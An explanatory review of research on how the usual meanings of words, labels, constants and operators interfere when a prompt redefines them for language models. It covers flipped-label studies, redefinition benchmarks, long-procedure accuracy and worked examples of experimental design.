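# How learned word meanings interfere with new instructions in language models

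## Familiar words with new definitions: the problem and how it is tested

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it in stages, the first and largest of which is pretraining, where the model learns to predict text from a vast corpus of web pages, books and code. The model learns what words mean from how they are used. For example, it learns what "sort" does from the many places where the word is followed by a list in order. The usual meaning of a word or symbol is what it ordinarily stands for, as the model learned it in pretraining.

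After training, people direct the model with a prompt, the text it responds to. The model can often do a new task from instructions or a few examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights, the numbers that training adjusted. Researchers call this in-context learning. A prompt can also give a word a local definition, a meaning that holds only for the present task, such as "In this task, SORT means reverse the list."

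Redefining a word in the prompt does not change the model's weights, so the word's old associations remain. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that in-context learning comes from the model's tendency to produce the most likely completion of its context. If so, the word "SORT" and the sentence that redefines it each make a different completion more likely, since both are part of the context. Interference occurs when the usual meaning affects an answer that should depend only on the definition in the prompt.

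### Where a local definition takes precedence

People routinely redefine familiar words, and readers have to accept the new meanings. Philosophers call such definitions stipulative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a stipulative definition carries no commitment that the new meaning agrees with earlier uses of the term.

Statutes often give familiar words new definitions. Department of Justice Canada's *Definitions*, a guide for people who draft legislation, quotes the Canadian Criminal Code, where "cattle" includes any horse, mule, ass, pig, sheep or goat. The guide gives this as an example of a definition to avoid, explaining that readers struggle to remember meanings that differ from their own, so people have this difficulty as well as language models.

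Contracts also give terms their own definitions, but a term's usual meaning can help when its definition is ambiguous. In *Chartbrook Ltd v Persimmon Homes Ltd & Ors* (2009), the House of Lords considered a payment that depended on a "Minimum Guaranteed Residential Unit Value", which the contract defined with a formula. The trial judge reasoned that defined terms might as well be algebraic symbols, and gave no weight to what the label suggested. On his reading, the builder owed £4,484,862. Lord Hoffmann thought that the labels in a contract "are seldom arbitrary" and can help resolve an ambiguous definition. Partly for that reason, the Lords preferred the builder's reading, which came to £897,051. A well-made experiment on interference uses unambiguous definitions, so any influence from the usual meaning is an error.

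Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, part of the manual for the coding tool Claude Code, explains that a software team can create its own command, such as `/deploy`, by writing a file of instructions. A project's own `code-review` file replaces the tool's built-in command of that name. Ordinary software selects the file, so learned meanings can't interfere at that step, but the model must then carry out the team's version of a code review rather than the kind it met in pretraining. *PromptMN* (2026), a notation for writing prompts, has an explicit rule that a new keyword's definition overrides an existing one, but the rule does not guarantee that a model will follow the new definition.

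Examiners also give students familiar symbols with new definitions. AoPS Wiki's *1993 AJHSME Problems/Problem 9* reproduces an American school contest question in which a table redefines `*`, so that, for example, `3*2 = 1`. The student must work out `(2*4)*(1*3)`. Under the table, each bracket equals 3, and `3*3` equals 4. A student who forgets the table and multiplies as usual gets 24, which is not among the five choices. A 2007 question in the University of Texas at Austin's *Contest Problem Examples* instead defines operations for `@` and `#`. Neither symbol has a usual meaning in arithmetic, so a student who forgets the definitions cannot continue.

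### A worked example

The same contrast can be built into a task for a language model. Suppose that a prompt contains these lines:

```
SORT: reverse the list.
DROP: append 0 to the list.
Apply SORT, then DROP, to [4, 1, 3].
```

Reversing the list gives [3, 1, 4], and appending 0 gives [3, 1, 4, 0]. With the usual meanings, "sort" puts the numbers in ascending order and "drop" deletes the last item, which leaves [1, 3]. A model can also apply the new definition to one word but not the other.

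| Meaning applied to SORT | Meaning applied to DROP | List after SORT | Final list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local: reverse | Local: append 0 | [3, 1, 4] | [3, 1, 4, 0] (correct) |
| Usual: ascending order | Local: append 0 | [1, 3, 4] | [1, 3, 4, 0] |
| Local: reverse | Usual: delete the last item | [3, 1, 4] | [3, 1] |
| Usual: ascending order | Usual: delete the last item | [1, 3, 4] | [1, 3] |

All four final lists differ with this input, so a wrong answer points to the word that caused it. If the list had been [4, 3, 1], reversing and sorting would both have produced [1, 3, 4], and an error on SORT would have gone unnoticed. An answer outside the table, such as [3, 4, 1, 0], suggests a different fault, perhaps an incorrect reversal.

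SORT and DROP are misleading keywords here because each usually means a different operation from the one the prompt defines. To measure the harm this does, an experimenter changes the keywords but keeps the operations the same. REVERSE and PAD are fitting keywords, whose usual meanings match the prompt's definitions, and BLICK and ZORP are neutral keywords, which suggest no particular operation. The correct answer is [3, 1, 4, 0] in all three versions. The same design applies to code, where one benchmark runs programs with their operators swapped.

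### Familiarity loss and conflict loss

In an invented example, a model that has done many such tasks scores 95 percent with fitting keywords, 85 percent with neutral ones and 60 percent with misleading ones. The 10-point drop from fitting to neutral is the familiarity loss. With a neutral keyword such as BLICK, the model has to rely on the definition alone. The 25-point drop from neutral to misleading is the conflict loss. It is the better measure of interference because neither version has a helpful word and only the misleading one has a harmful word.

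Without the neutral version, the experimenter sees only the scores of 95 and 60 percent and cannot tell how much of the 35-point drop is familiarity loss and how much is conflict loss. If the model would also have scored 60 percent with BLICK and ZORP, the whole drop is familiarity loss. The model needed a hint, "SORT" did no more damage than a nonsense word would have, and replacing it with BLICK would gain nothing. If the model would have scored 95 percent with BLICK and ZORP, the whole drop is conflict loss, and the same replacement would gain 35 points. A study that compares only neutral and misleading keywords can measure conflict loss, but not how much a good name would have helped.

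Some words are more neutral than others. A made-up word may resemble a real one or break into several tokens, the chunks of text a model processes. So it is better to use several neutral words in the comparison than just one.

### Long procedures fail with harmless words too

A model can also get a defined procedure wrong because it loses its place. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, measured this in a setting with no misleading keywords. Each of their prompts sets out an arithmetic procedure in full. It assigns two input numbers to S1 and S2, and every later step adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides earlier values. With inputs 8 and 7, one short procedure goes:

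```
S3 = S1 + S2   (15)
S4 = S3 - S2   (8)
S5 = S4 - S2   (1)
S6 = S4 - S2   (1)
S7 = S2 + S5   (8)
```

The plus and minus signs kept their usual meanings. Procedures had between 5 and 95 steps, and a look-back setting from 1 to 7 controlled how far back a step's values could come from. Panda and colleagues ran 55,000 problems on 15 open models with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters (weights). Their main score was first-answer accuracy, the share of problems on which a model's first answer was right.

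Averaged over the models, that share fell from 63 percent at 5 steps to 20 percent at 95. Extending the look-back to seven steps lowered it by about 24 more points. Over the whole test, gpt-oss-120b scored highest at 60.0 percent, followed by DeepSeek-V3.2 at 56.6 and Kimi-K2.5 at 56.3, while Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 scored 1.5. Many failures were not calculation errors. On long procedures, models more often wrote out fewer steps than the procedure had or gave no readable answer. They almost never corrected a wrong first answer. On the short procedure above, the Mistral model answered 12, worked through every step correctly to reach 8, and then answered 12 again.

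Two features of the test complicate the result. Some of the arithmetic was hard, with products as large as 10 to the power 190, and models scored about 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. The prompt also gave conflicting instructions to show all intermediate steps and to output "only the tagged answer". This may have led some models to skip steps, but the instructions were the same for procedures of every length, so the conflict does not readily explain why accuracy fell as procedures got longer.

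Compounding errors are part of the explanation. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes *n* steps without a mistake with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99 percent per step, it would complete 95 steps without a mistake about 38 percent of the time. The averages that Panda and colleagues report do not follow one such curve. Their 63 percent at 5 steps implies about 91 percent per step, which would put accuracy at 95 steps near zero. An average over strong and weak models need not follow a single curve, because the strong models keep it higher at long lengths.

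Accuracy on each step can also fall as a task goes on. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter English words, and asked for a running total as the words came in. These are local definitions of familiar words, but everyday words seldom have a competing number attached to them, so they act much like neutral keywords. Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven models in the main experiment, was nearly perfect on the first word, but fewer than half of its runs were still free of mistakes after 15 turns. When the researchers put wrong totals in the earlier turns, later accuracy dropped further. The wrong totals did not have this effect on Qwen3 models in their reasoning mode, in which they write out a long chain of thought (intermediate steps) before answering. When given all the words at once, GPT-5 handled 2,176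 steps with at least 80 percent accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet handled 432.

Language models can sometimes complete long procedures correctly. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard algorithm that turns a message into a short fingerprint, through 196 dependent calls to small programs. The programs did the arithmetic, and the model had to carry four large numbers from each call to the next. On one hosting service, 34 runs finished, and 21 of them produced the right fingerprint. Another 71 runs there did not finish, although some of these were development runs that the experimenters had abandoned. Keeping the model's own reasoning in its context made the largest difference.

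Panda and colleagues did not test commercial frontier models, and newer ones still become less accurate on some tasks as the tasks get longer. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), where models write code for working 3D scenes, GPT-6 Astra's score on 13-step tasks was about a fifth of its score on short ones. Its score fell much less when it worked through the coding tool Codex CLI.

The same pattern appeared earlier in *ProcBench* (Fujisawa, Nobe and colleagues, 2024), which tested seven models on 23 kinds of task, each with the full procedure in the prompt and between 2 and 25 steps. The best model overall, OpenAI's o1-preview, got every intermediate state right on 66 percent of the short problems (up to 6 steps) and 33 percent of the long ones (17 or more). One of the hardest tasks asked models to sort a string alphabetically by a prescribed series of swaps, and they failed even though "sort" had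 its usual meaning.

An experiment on misleading keywords therefore has to compare versions of equal length, and even then the size of the conflict loss depends on that length. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model gets 99 percent of single steps right with neutral keywords and 97 percent with misleading ones. The conflict loss is 2 points on one step. Over 20 steps, if errors compound independently, accuracy falls to 81.8 percent with neutral keywords and 54.4 percent with misleading ones, a loss of 27.4 points.

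The wrong answers help to distinguish the two causes. A model that loses its place can go wrong almost anywhere, while one that sorts when it should reverse produces [1, 3, 4, 0], and may do so on every attempt. Such repeated errors are hard to remove by sampling several answers and keeping the most common one. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long reasoning tasks, found that majority voting could not correct a procedure once the model was consistently wrong on even one step.

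## Misleading instructions and flipped labels

In the early 2020s, researchers found that language models did better on many tasks when the prompt described the task in ordinary sentences. A common explanation was that instructions help models in the same way they help people. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested this by giving models the wrong instructions. Their models are several generations behind those of December 2026, so the numbers are of historical interest, but later studies still build on their experimental design.

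### Prompts that describe the wrong task

The task was natural language inference, in which the model decides whether one piece of text follows from another. For example, "No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet" does not imply that somebody found them. Webson and Pavlick took such pairs from a standard dataset, Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE), and placed them in more than 30 handwritten prompts of five kinds. The model always had to answer "yes" or "no". The table gives an example of each kind of prompt, with the median accuracy of T0 3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, after 32 labelled examples.

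| Kind of prompt | Wording added to the two texts | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructive | Are we justified in saying that "…"? | 75.5 |
| Irrelevant | Single-family zoning is bad for American cities. | 76.0 |
| Moderately misleading | Can that be paraphrased as "…"? | 74.9 |
| Extremely misleading | Is this a sports news? | 72.6 |
| Null | (none) | 69.7 |

T0's developers had already trained it further on many tasks phrased as instructions, a process called instruction tuning, but they had left out inference tasks. T0 then did as well with a sentence about zoning as with a correct instruction. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, showed much the same pattern when given 16 examples. Its median score was 65.3 percent with instructive prompts, 65.0 with moderately misleading ones, 61.7 with extremely misleading ones and 61.0 with irrelevant ones, and the differences were not statistically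 significant.

A model that followed the instruction to judge whether a text was sports news would do no better than chance at the inference task. High accuracy under that prompt therefore suggested that the model had made little use of the instruction. But the models also had labelled examples, from which they could have learned the right task despite the instruction. GPT-3 had these examples in its prompt, and Webson and Pavlick trained the other models on them.

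Tests without examples avoid this problem. T0++, a version of T0 with 11 billion parameters and more instruction tuning, scored 77.6 percent when the prompt asked "Is this grammatically correct?" and 77.3 percent when it asked "Are we justified in saying that…?" All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that followed the grammar prompt would have answered "yes" every time and scored 52.7 percent.

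The wording of the prompt still affected T0++. Without examples, it scored between 77 and 87 percent across the ten instructive prompts, but only 53 percent with the sports question and 48 percent with "Is this French?" It was the only model in the study whose accuracy differed significantly between instructive prompts and every other kind. Details that had little to do with meaning also affected some models. ALBERT, a small model with 235 million parameters, and T0 3B both did much worse with irrelevant prompts when Webson and Pavlick removed the quotation marks and question marks.

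*Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (Kung and Peng, 2023) found that the content of instructions also makes little difference during instruction tuning. Kung and Peng trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model on hundreds of tasks and reduced each task's definition to a list of allowed answers, or to nothing if the task called for free text. The model did almost as well on new tasks as one trained with full definitions. Much of the benefit of training seems to have come from learning which answers were allowed. With one training example per task, the model scored 43 percent on new classification tasks, while random guessing among the allowed answers scored 42.6 percent.

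Alpaca-7B, which had learned from more varied instructions, depended more on them. When Kung and Peng removed the definitions at test time, its score on free-text tasks, which measures overlap with the expected answer, fell from 44.4 to 34.8. Its classification score fell by only 3.4 points.

### People given the same prompts

Webson and Pavlick had assumed that people would do badly with both irrelevant and misleading prompts. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* with 504 crowd workers, after excluding those who answered implausibly fast. Each worker saw one test question, with no examples or feedback.

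The researchers also improved the misleading prompts by choosing text pairs for which the misleading question and the inference question had opposite answers. In one item, the first text stated that a male rabbit is a buck and a female rabbit is a doe. The misleading question was whether this text had many words in common with the sentence "A female rabbit is called a buck". The answer is yes, but the sentence does not follow from the text, so a person or model that answers "no" has probably answered the inference question instead.

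People mostly did what the misleading prompts asked. When a prompt asked whether two texts had the same meaning, they judged the meaning and scored zero on inference. On the same prompt, T0++ and GPT-4 scored 100 percent on inference, and Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 scored 60 percent. Each misleading prompt came with only five text pairs, so the result for a single prompt is weak evidence. Across all the misleading prompts, GPT-4 (the June 2023 version) behaved more like people than the other three models, although its results varied a lot from prompt to prompt.

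People and models performed similarly with irrelevant prompts. When a complaint about Middle English grammar was placed between the two texts, people scored 79 percent on inference and the four models scored between 67 and 83 percent. People apparently guessed that they should say whether the second text was true, given the first. So a high score with an irrelevant prompt does not show that a model failed to read it. Misleading prompts are the better test because people followed them, while most of the models often did not.

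A small pilot study with students also weakens the evidence from the earlier tests with examples. Each student answered 32 questions under one prompt, and some were told after each answer whether it was correct for the inference task. One student, whose prompt asked about paraphrases, soon noticed that the feedback didn't match that task and switched to inference. A student with the same prompt and no feedback kept judging paraphrases. A good score after many labelled examples can therefore come from understanding a misleading instruction and then dropping it. Only eight students received feedback, so the pilot is weak evidence of how common this is.

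### Flipped and unrelated labels

Changing the answer words, or labels, could greatly affect a model's performance even when changing the question seemed to make no difference. Webson and Pavlick also tried prompts in which "no" meant that the second text followed from the first and "yes" meant that it did not. After 32 examples, ALBERT's median accuracy was 22.2 points lower with these reversed labels than with the ordinary ones. T0 3B learned faster from a misleading question with "yes" and "no" as answers than from a correct question with "cat" and "dog".

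*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) studies labels more systematically, using only in-context learning. In an invented example of its sentiment task, the prompt shows the first two reviews below with their labels, and the model must label the third.

| Review | Ordinary labels | Flipped labels | Unrelated labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warm, funny film. | Positive | Negative | Bar |
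| Two hours of boredom. | Negative | Positive | Foo |
| A joy from start to finish. | Positive (answer) | Negative (answer) | Bar (answer) |

With ordinary labels, a model can get the third review right by following the examples or by using what "positive" means, so we can't tell from its score which it did. With unrelated labels, it has only the examples to go on. With flipped labels, the examples and the labels' usual meanings point to opposite answers. These three conditions correspond to fitting, neutral and misleading keywords, except that the model has to work out the new meaning from examples instead of reading a definition.

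Wei and colleagues used seven classification datasets, usually with 16 examples of each class in the prompt and 100 test questions per dataset. In the flipped condition, they scored answers against the original labels, so a score below chance (50 percent) means the model has begun to follow the flipped examples. The table shows the main results by model size.

| Models | Parameters | Accuracy with flipped labels | Result with unrelated labels |
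|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | about 350 million to 175 billion | No lower than about chance | The largest model lost the most on many tasks |
| PaLM | 8, 62 and 540 billion | As low as 31 percent | On RTE, near chance at 8 and 62 billion, well above it at 540 billion |
| Flan-PaLM (PaLM after instruction tuning) | 8, 62 and 540 billion | Not below chance | At 8 billion, 9.6 points better than PaLM |
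| text-davinci-002 | not public | 22.5 percent | Very small loss |

text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned model from OpenAI, had scored 90.3 percent with ordinary labels. Its 22.5 percent with flipped labels means that it gave the flipped answer at most 77.5 percent of the time. Even one of the models that adapted best was therefore about 13 points worse at following the reversed labels than the ordinary ones.

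Wei and colleagues also compared flipped labels with unrelated ones, this time counting the flipped answer as correct. The difference in scores is the conflict loss. Models almost always did better with unrelated labels, and the largest gap was 74 points, for text-curie-001 on film reviews. That model scored 94 percent with unrelated labels in another test on the same dataset, so it would have scored about 20 percent with flipped ones. It could learn from the examples, but not when the labels "positive" and "negative" were swapped.

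The gap was widest for medium-sized models. Small models often did no better than chance with unrelated labels, so they had little accuracy to lose. The largest models were better at following the flipped examples. A small conflict loss can therefore mean either that a model handles the conflict well or that it cannot do the task even with unrelated labels.

Instruction tuning made PaLM models better at learning unrelated labels but worse at following flipped ones. Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version, has the same pretraining as PaLM, so the difference between them comes from the tuning. Wei and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning strengthens both the use of word meanings and the ability to learn from examples. Google's *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further training with arbitrary labels made Flan-PaLM models much better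 at following flipped labels.

Wei and colleagues described following flipped labels as an ability that emerges with scale, but later results suggest that size is less decisive. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels than with ordinary ones, even with as many examples as the experiment allowed. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. With flipped examples, their answers matched the flipped labels 51.6 percent of the time on one set of film reviews and 52.6 percent on another, about the same as random guessing between two labels. The paper also reports that models never "overrode" the usual meaning, but its measure could only give zero because it counts only answers that match both the true label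 and its opposite.

By contrast, every model tested in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) learned from examples with flipped labels, including two models with only 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters. One task was hate-speech detection with "hate" and "non-hate" swapped. The models included transformers, the standard design for language models, and alternatives to them. The paper measured how much the examples improved accuracy, so a model that improved may still be unreliable.

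The task may explain part of the disagreement. Wei and colleagues could not explain why even small models moved towards the flipped labels on one dataset, where the task was to classify sentences as subjective or objective. The number of examples also matters. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model learned to follow flipped labels for financial news, but it needed many more examples than it did to take on a persona.

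### Ignoring an instruction and being drawn by its words

Misleading questions often did little harm, as though the models ignored meaning, while misleading labels did a great deal, as though the models relied on it too heavily. These results are compatible because they reflect different failures, and one model can have both.

The instruction's words had too little effect on T0++ when it judged inference even though the prompt asked about "the same meaning". It would have given the opposite answer if it had done the task those words describe. text-curie-001 failed with flipped labels but easily learned the same classification with "foo" and "bar", so the meanings of the original label words affected it too much. T0 3B showed both problems, responding little to the question and strongly to "yes" and "no".

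The two tests also score the same behavior differently, which adds to the confusion. A model that always answers "yes" when the second text follows from the first will look robust in the misleading-question test, which scores answers on inference, but it will fail when the examples reverse "yes" and "no".

A neutral keyword can separate the two failures. In the earlier list task, a model that doesn't use the definitions will fail with both BLICK and SORT, while a model that uses them but is influenced by the familiar word's usual meaning will fail only with SORT.

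### Task words in a harmless phrase

A word can also affect the answer when it is irrelevant to the task. In *Superfluous Instruction*, Suzuki, Sakai and colleagues (2025) added to prompts a phrase that should have changed nothing: "Answer the following question without generating unrelated text". They then replaced "text" with words such as "questions", "summaries" or "hypotheses", chosen because they are typical of particular tasks in FLAN, the collection of instruction templates used to tune all three models in the study.

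The version with "text" is a control for the accuracy a model loses just because the prompt is longer and odder. In the table, the control column averages over ten synonyms of "unrelated", and the last column averages over eight task words. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and BBH is a set of 23 difficult tasks.

| Model | Test | No added phrase | Phrase with "text" | Phrase with a task word |
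|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 XL (3 billion) | MMLU | 47.1 | 46.8 | 45.8 |
| FLAN-T5 XL (3 billion) | BBH | 33.7 | 30.3 | 26.3 |
| FLAN-T5 XXL (11 billion) | MMLU | 52.5 | 49.1 | 45.8 |
| FLAN-T5 XXL (11 billion) | BBH | 41.0 | 33.1 | 31.2 |
| FLAN-UL2 (20 billion) | MMLU | 53.1 | 48.8 | 33.3 |
| FLAN-UL2 (20 billion) | BBH | 34.5 | 20.9 | 14.7 |

The phrase alone lowered scores, and on BBH it accounted for more than half of the loss in the two larger models. The task words lowered every score further. Their largest effect was on FLAN-UL2's MMLU score, which fell 4 points with the phrase and another 15 with the task words. The larger models lost more than the smallest one, but FLAN-UL2 also had a different base model, so size may not be the reason.

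The effect varied widely by word. FLAN-UL2's score on MMLU fell 1.2 points with "answers" and 35.1 points with "questions". The larger drop left the score at about 18 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing among MMLU's four options. Suzuki and colleagues counted only exact matches as correct, so some of the loss may come from replies in the wrong form rather than wrong choices.

The task words were common in the instruction-tuning templates, so the associations behind this effect may come more from that stage than from pretraining. The study's three models were also fairly old and had all learned from the same templates. Newer models with more varied training may be less sensitive to these particular words.

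### Grammatical patterns

Language models can learn associations with a sentence's grammar as well as with its words. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) describes a model that answered "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense question with the same sequence of parts of speech. This example alone is weak evidence, since the word "Paris" might be enough to produce the answer "France".

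Shaib and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment. They gave OLMo-2, a family of open models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, further training on 21,606 statements of fact. Each type of fact had its own grammatical pattern. A statement about a country, for instance, could say that a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" it. The researchers then tested the models on facts in their usual pattern and in a pattern that belonged to another type of fact. They also changed the wording. These are the results for the instruction-tuned 13-billion-parameter model, in percent correct:

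| Wording | Pattern from training | Another type's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94 | 40 |
| Synonyms | 93 | 42 |
| Antonyms | 93 | 56 |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 13 | 24 |
| Paraphrase with different grammar | 84 | 50 |

Putting antonyms into the familiar pattern changed the meaning of the sentence but lowered the model's accuracy by only one point. Moving the fact to another pattern lowered accuracy by 54 points, although the new sentence still stated a general connection between the same two things. The grammar evidently had a large effect on whether the model gave the learned answer. But putting random words into the familiar pattern lowered accuracy to 13 percent, and to no more than 24 percent in the two smaller models. Nonsense with the right grammar was usually not enough to produce the learned answer, so the Paris example is an extreme case.

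The researchers also looked for the effect in models they had not trained, using templates from a later version of FLAN. On an inference task, GPT-4o gave the expected answer to 89 percent of nonsense prompts that followed familiar patterns and 74 percent of those that followed other patterns. But it gave the expected answer to only 44 percent of prompts that used synonyms in familiar patterns. Nonsense prompts should not be easier than sensible ones, so something other than grammar probably affected these scores.

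This second test's definition of a familiar pattern is also a problem. Shaib and colleagues counted a pattern as familiar only if the model had answered correctly with its original wording, so the unfamiliar group contains the prompts that the model had already failed. Lower scores in that group would be likely even if grammar played no special part. The experiment with OLMo-2's added training does not have this weakness, because the researchers decided in advance which patterns belonged to which facts. They could confirm only for OLMo-2-7B that the templates had been part of a model's original training, and they did not test reasoning models.

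## Constants and logic gates with new definitions

In the flipped-label tests, the model had to work out a new meaning from examples. A prompt can also state the new meaning outright, as in "Redefine π as 462". Constants, units and logical operators suit this kind of test because their usual meanings are exact, so an answer that relies on the old meaning is easy to recognise.

### Inverse scaling and the redefinition task

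Larger language models usually do better than smaller ones. When they do worse, researchers call it inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find tasks with this property. The contest drew 99 submissions and gave prizes to 11, including one called Redefine.

Each of Redefine's 1,244 items gives a familiar symbol or word a new meaning and then asks a simple question. One prompt redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit, with 4 and 3 as the choices. Other items change how to read an expression. One tells the model to view a number as text, without computing anything, and asks for the first digit of 998+109. The correct answer is 9, but a model that does the addition gets 1107 and answers 1. Crowd workers agreed with the intended answer on every item they checked.

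The researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two answers, so the model could not decline to answer. In every series of models they tested, the largest did worse than the smallest. The smallest models all beat chance, but the largest scored at or below chance in more than half of the series, including DeepMind's Chinchilla and Google's PaLM, both now obsolete.

McKenzie and colleagues think that larger models rely more on what they learned in pretraining, and so less on the prompt. That may be right, but small models may have gotten some answers right just by copying. In the π item, the correct answer is 4, which is the first digit of the only number in the prompt, so a model could copy it without knowing anything about π.

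Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the contest's eleven tasks on PaLM models with up to 540 billion parameters. The largest was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the original contest. The downward trend reversed or disappeared on seven tasks but continued on the other four, including Redefine. Adding a single solved item to the prompt made the Redefine trend roughly flat and improved the largest model's score. Adding a chain of thought to that item raised only the largest model's score further, by about 6 points.

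### Fifteen constants and sixteen units

In *Pitfalls of Scale*, Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) tested redefinition much more broadly, with 19 models. They redefined seven mathematical constants (π, e, the golden ratio φ, the square root of 2, the imaginary unit i, zero and infinity) and eight physical ones, such as the speed of light. They also redefined 16 units, including the minute, the kilogram and the byte. They chose new values at several levels of difficulty.

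| New value | Example for π | Example for the minute |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the usual one | 4.5 | 100 seconds |
| Very different | 500 | 500 million seconds |
| Unrealistic | −10 | −50 seconds |
| Another constant of similar size | φ | Not tested |
| Another constant of very different size | The Planck constant | Not tested |

The questions also had three levels of difficulty. For constants, the easiest usually asked for the first non-zero digit, the middle level asked for a simple calculation such as π times 3, and the hardest took several steps, as in "What is the Earth's surface area?" Models answered each question both in free text and by choosing from four options. The redefinition was a single line before the question, such as "Redefine π as 500", with no reason given.

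In an invented item of the same kind, the prompt redefines π as 100, and the model has to find the area (πr²) of a circle with a radius of 3.

| Reply | How the model could get there | Category in the study |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 × 3² | Correct |
| 28.27 | 3.14159 × 3² | Standard answer |
| 600 | 2 × 100 × 3, the formula for the circumference | Completely wrong |
| "π cannot be 100" | The model declines | Completely wrong |

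Only the second category points to interference. The study had no neutral version, such as a prompt that sets an unfamiliar symbol to 100, so it cannot measure conflict loss. But a reply of 28.27 is strong evidence that the model used the old value.

### Model size and the standard answer

The next table shows results for the hardest questions about constants, with free-form answers and no solved examples. Each figure is out of 15 questions, because the study asked one question per constant at each level. The last two columns count standard answers given after a redefinition.

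| Model | Correct without redefinition | Standard answer: unrealistic value | Standard answer: very different constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11 | 4 | 8 |
| Mistral 7B | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Mistral Large (123B) | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13 | 2 | 9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14 | 2 | 6 |

In both the Llama and Mistral families, the largest model returned the standard answer most often. This is partly because a model is unlikely to return the standard answer to a question it can't get right with the usual values, and Mistral 7B got only 5 of the 15 right with those values. This doesn't explain the difference between the two larger Llama models, which got about the same number right with the usual values, but that difference is only two or three questions.

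*Pitfalls of Scale* states in its abstract that performance degrades with scale, which is a stronger claim than its results support. Its main text reports that larger models also answered more of the redefined questions correctly. Correct answers and answers that use the original definition can both become more common if larger models make fewer errors of other kinds.

The trend also depended on the question. Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet never returned the standard answer on the two easier levels when the new values were unrealistic. Models that knew more constants tended to return fewer standard answers on the simple calculations (a correlation of −0.47 across models), but more on the hardest questions when a constant was given another constant's value (+0.67).

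Models made errors even on the easiest questions when the prompt redefined one constant as another. For example, when π was redefined as the Planck constant and the question asked for its first digit, the correct answer was 6. On the 15 questions of this kind, Mistral Large gave the answer based on the constant's usual value 10 times, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 5 times and Llama 3.1 405B 4 times. Stringli and colleagues suggest that naming a second constant activates the stored values of both. The task also has an extra step, since the model has to retrieve the second value before using it.

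The larger Llama models wrongly gave the standard answer more often when the questions were multiple choice. On the hardest questions where a constant was given a very different value, the 405B model chose the standard answer 14 times out of 15, up from 8 with free answers, and the 70B model chose it 11 times, up from 5. The standard answer was one of the four options, so these models no longer had to produce it.

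Changing the style of prompt helped somewhat. For half of the models, prompts with solved examples gave the lowest rate of standard answers on these questions. The gap between a model's best and worst prompting style averaged 16 points, or between two and three questions. Asking for a chain of thought did not reliably help, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking mode made little difference. That model dates from early 2025, so the result may not hold for later reasoning models.

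Models returned the standard answer less often for units than for constants. Stringli and colleagues report that larger models were again consistently worse, whatever the format, but their figures for free-form answers contradict this. With unrealistic values, Mistral 7B gave the standard answer to 10 of the 16 easiest unit questions, and Mistral Large gave it to none. Llama 3.1 405B did no worse than the 8B model at any question level, with either very different or unrealistic values. Claude 3 Opus gave no standard answers with unrealistic values.

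### Redefined operators and gates

Digital logic offers a similar test with operations instead of numbers. Its variables are either 0 or 1. In the usual notation, AB means "A and B", A + B means "A or B", and A' means "not A". A gate is a circuit component that carries out such an operation.

In *When Models Ignore Definitions*, Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 short prompts about logic and circuits and gave them to Claude Haiku 4.5, ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Only one of the five families of prompts tests redefinition. In most of the others, the right response can be to point out a problem with the question. The table gives accuracy in percent. The number of prompts in each family follows from the percentages and the total of 30.

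| Family | Prompts | Claude Haiku 4.5 | ChatGPT-5.2 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redefined operators and gates | 7 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 71.4 |
| Ambiguous hardware terms | 6 | 100 | 83.3 | 100 |
| Missing information | 7 | 85.7 | 100 | 71.4 |
| Contradictory premises | 5 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Easily misread tasks | 5 | 100 | 100 | 80 |

Gemini got 5 of the 7 redefinition prompts right, and the other two models got 6. The researchers recorded only one response per prompt. These results are enough to show that the error still occurs in models of that generation, but not to rank the models or estimate an error rate reliably.

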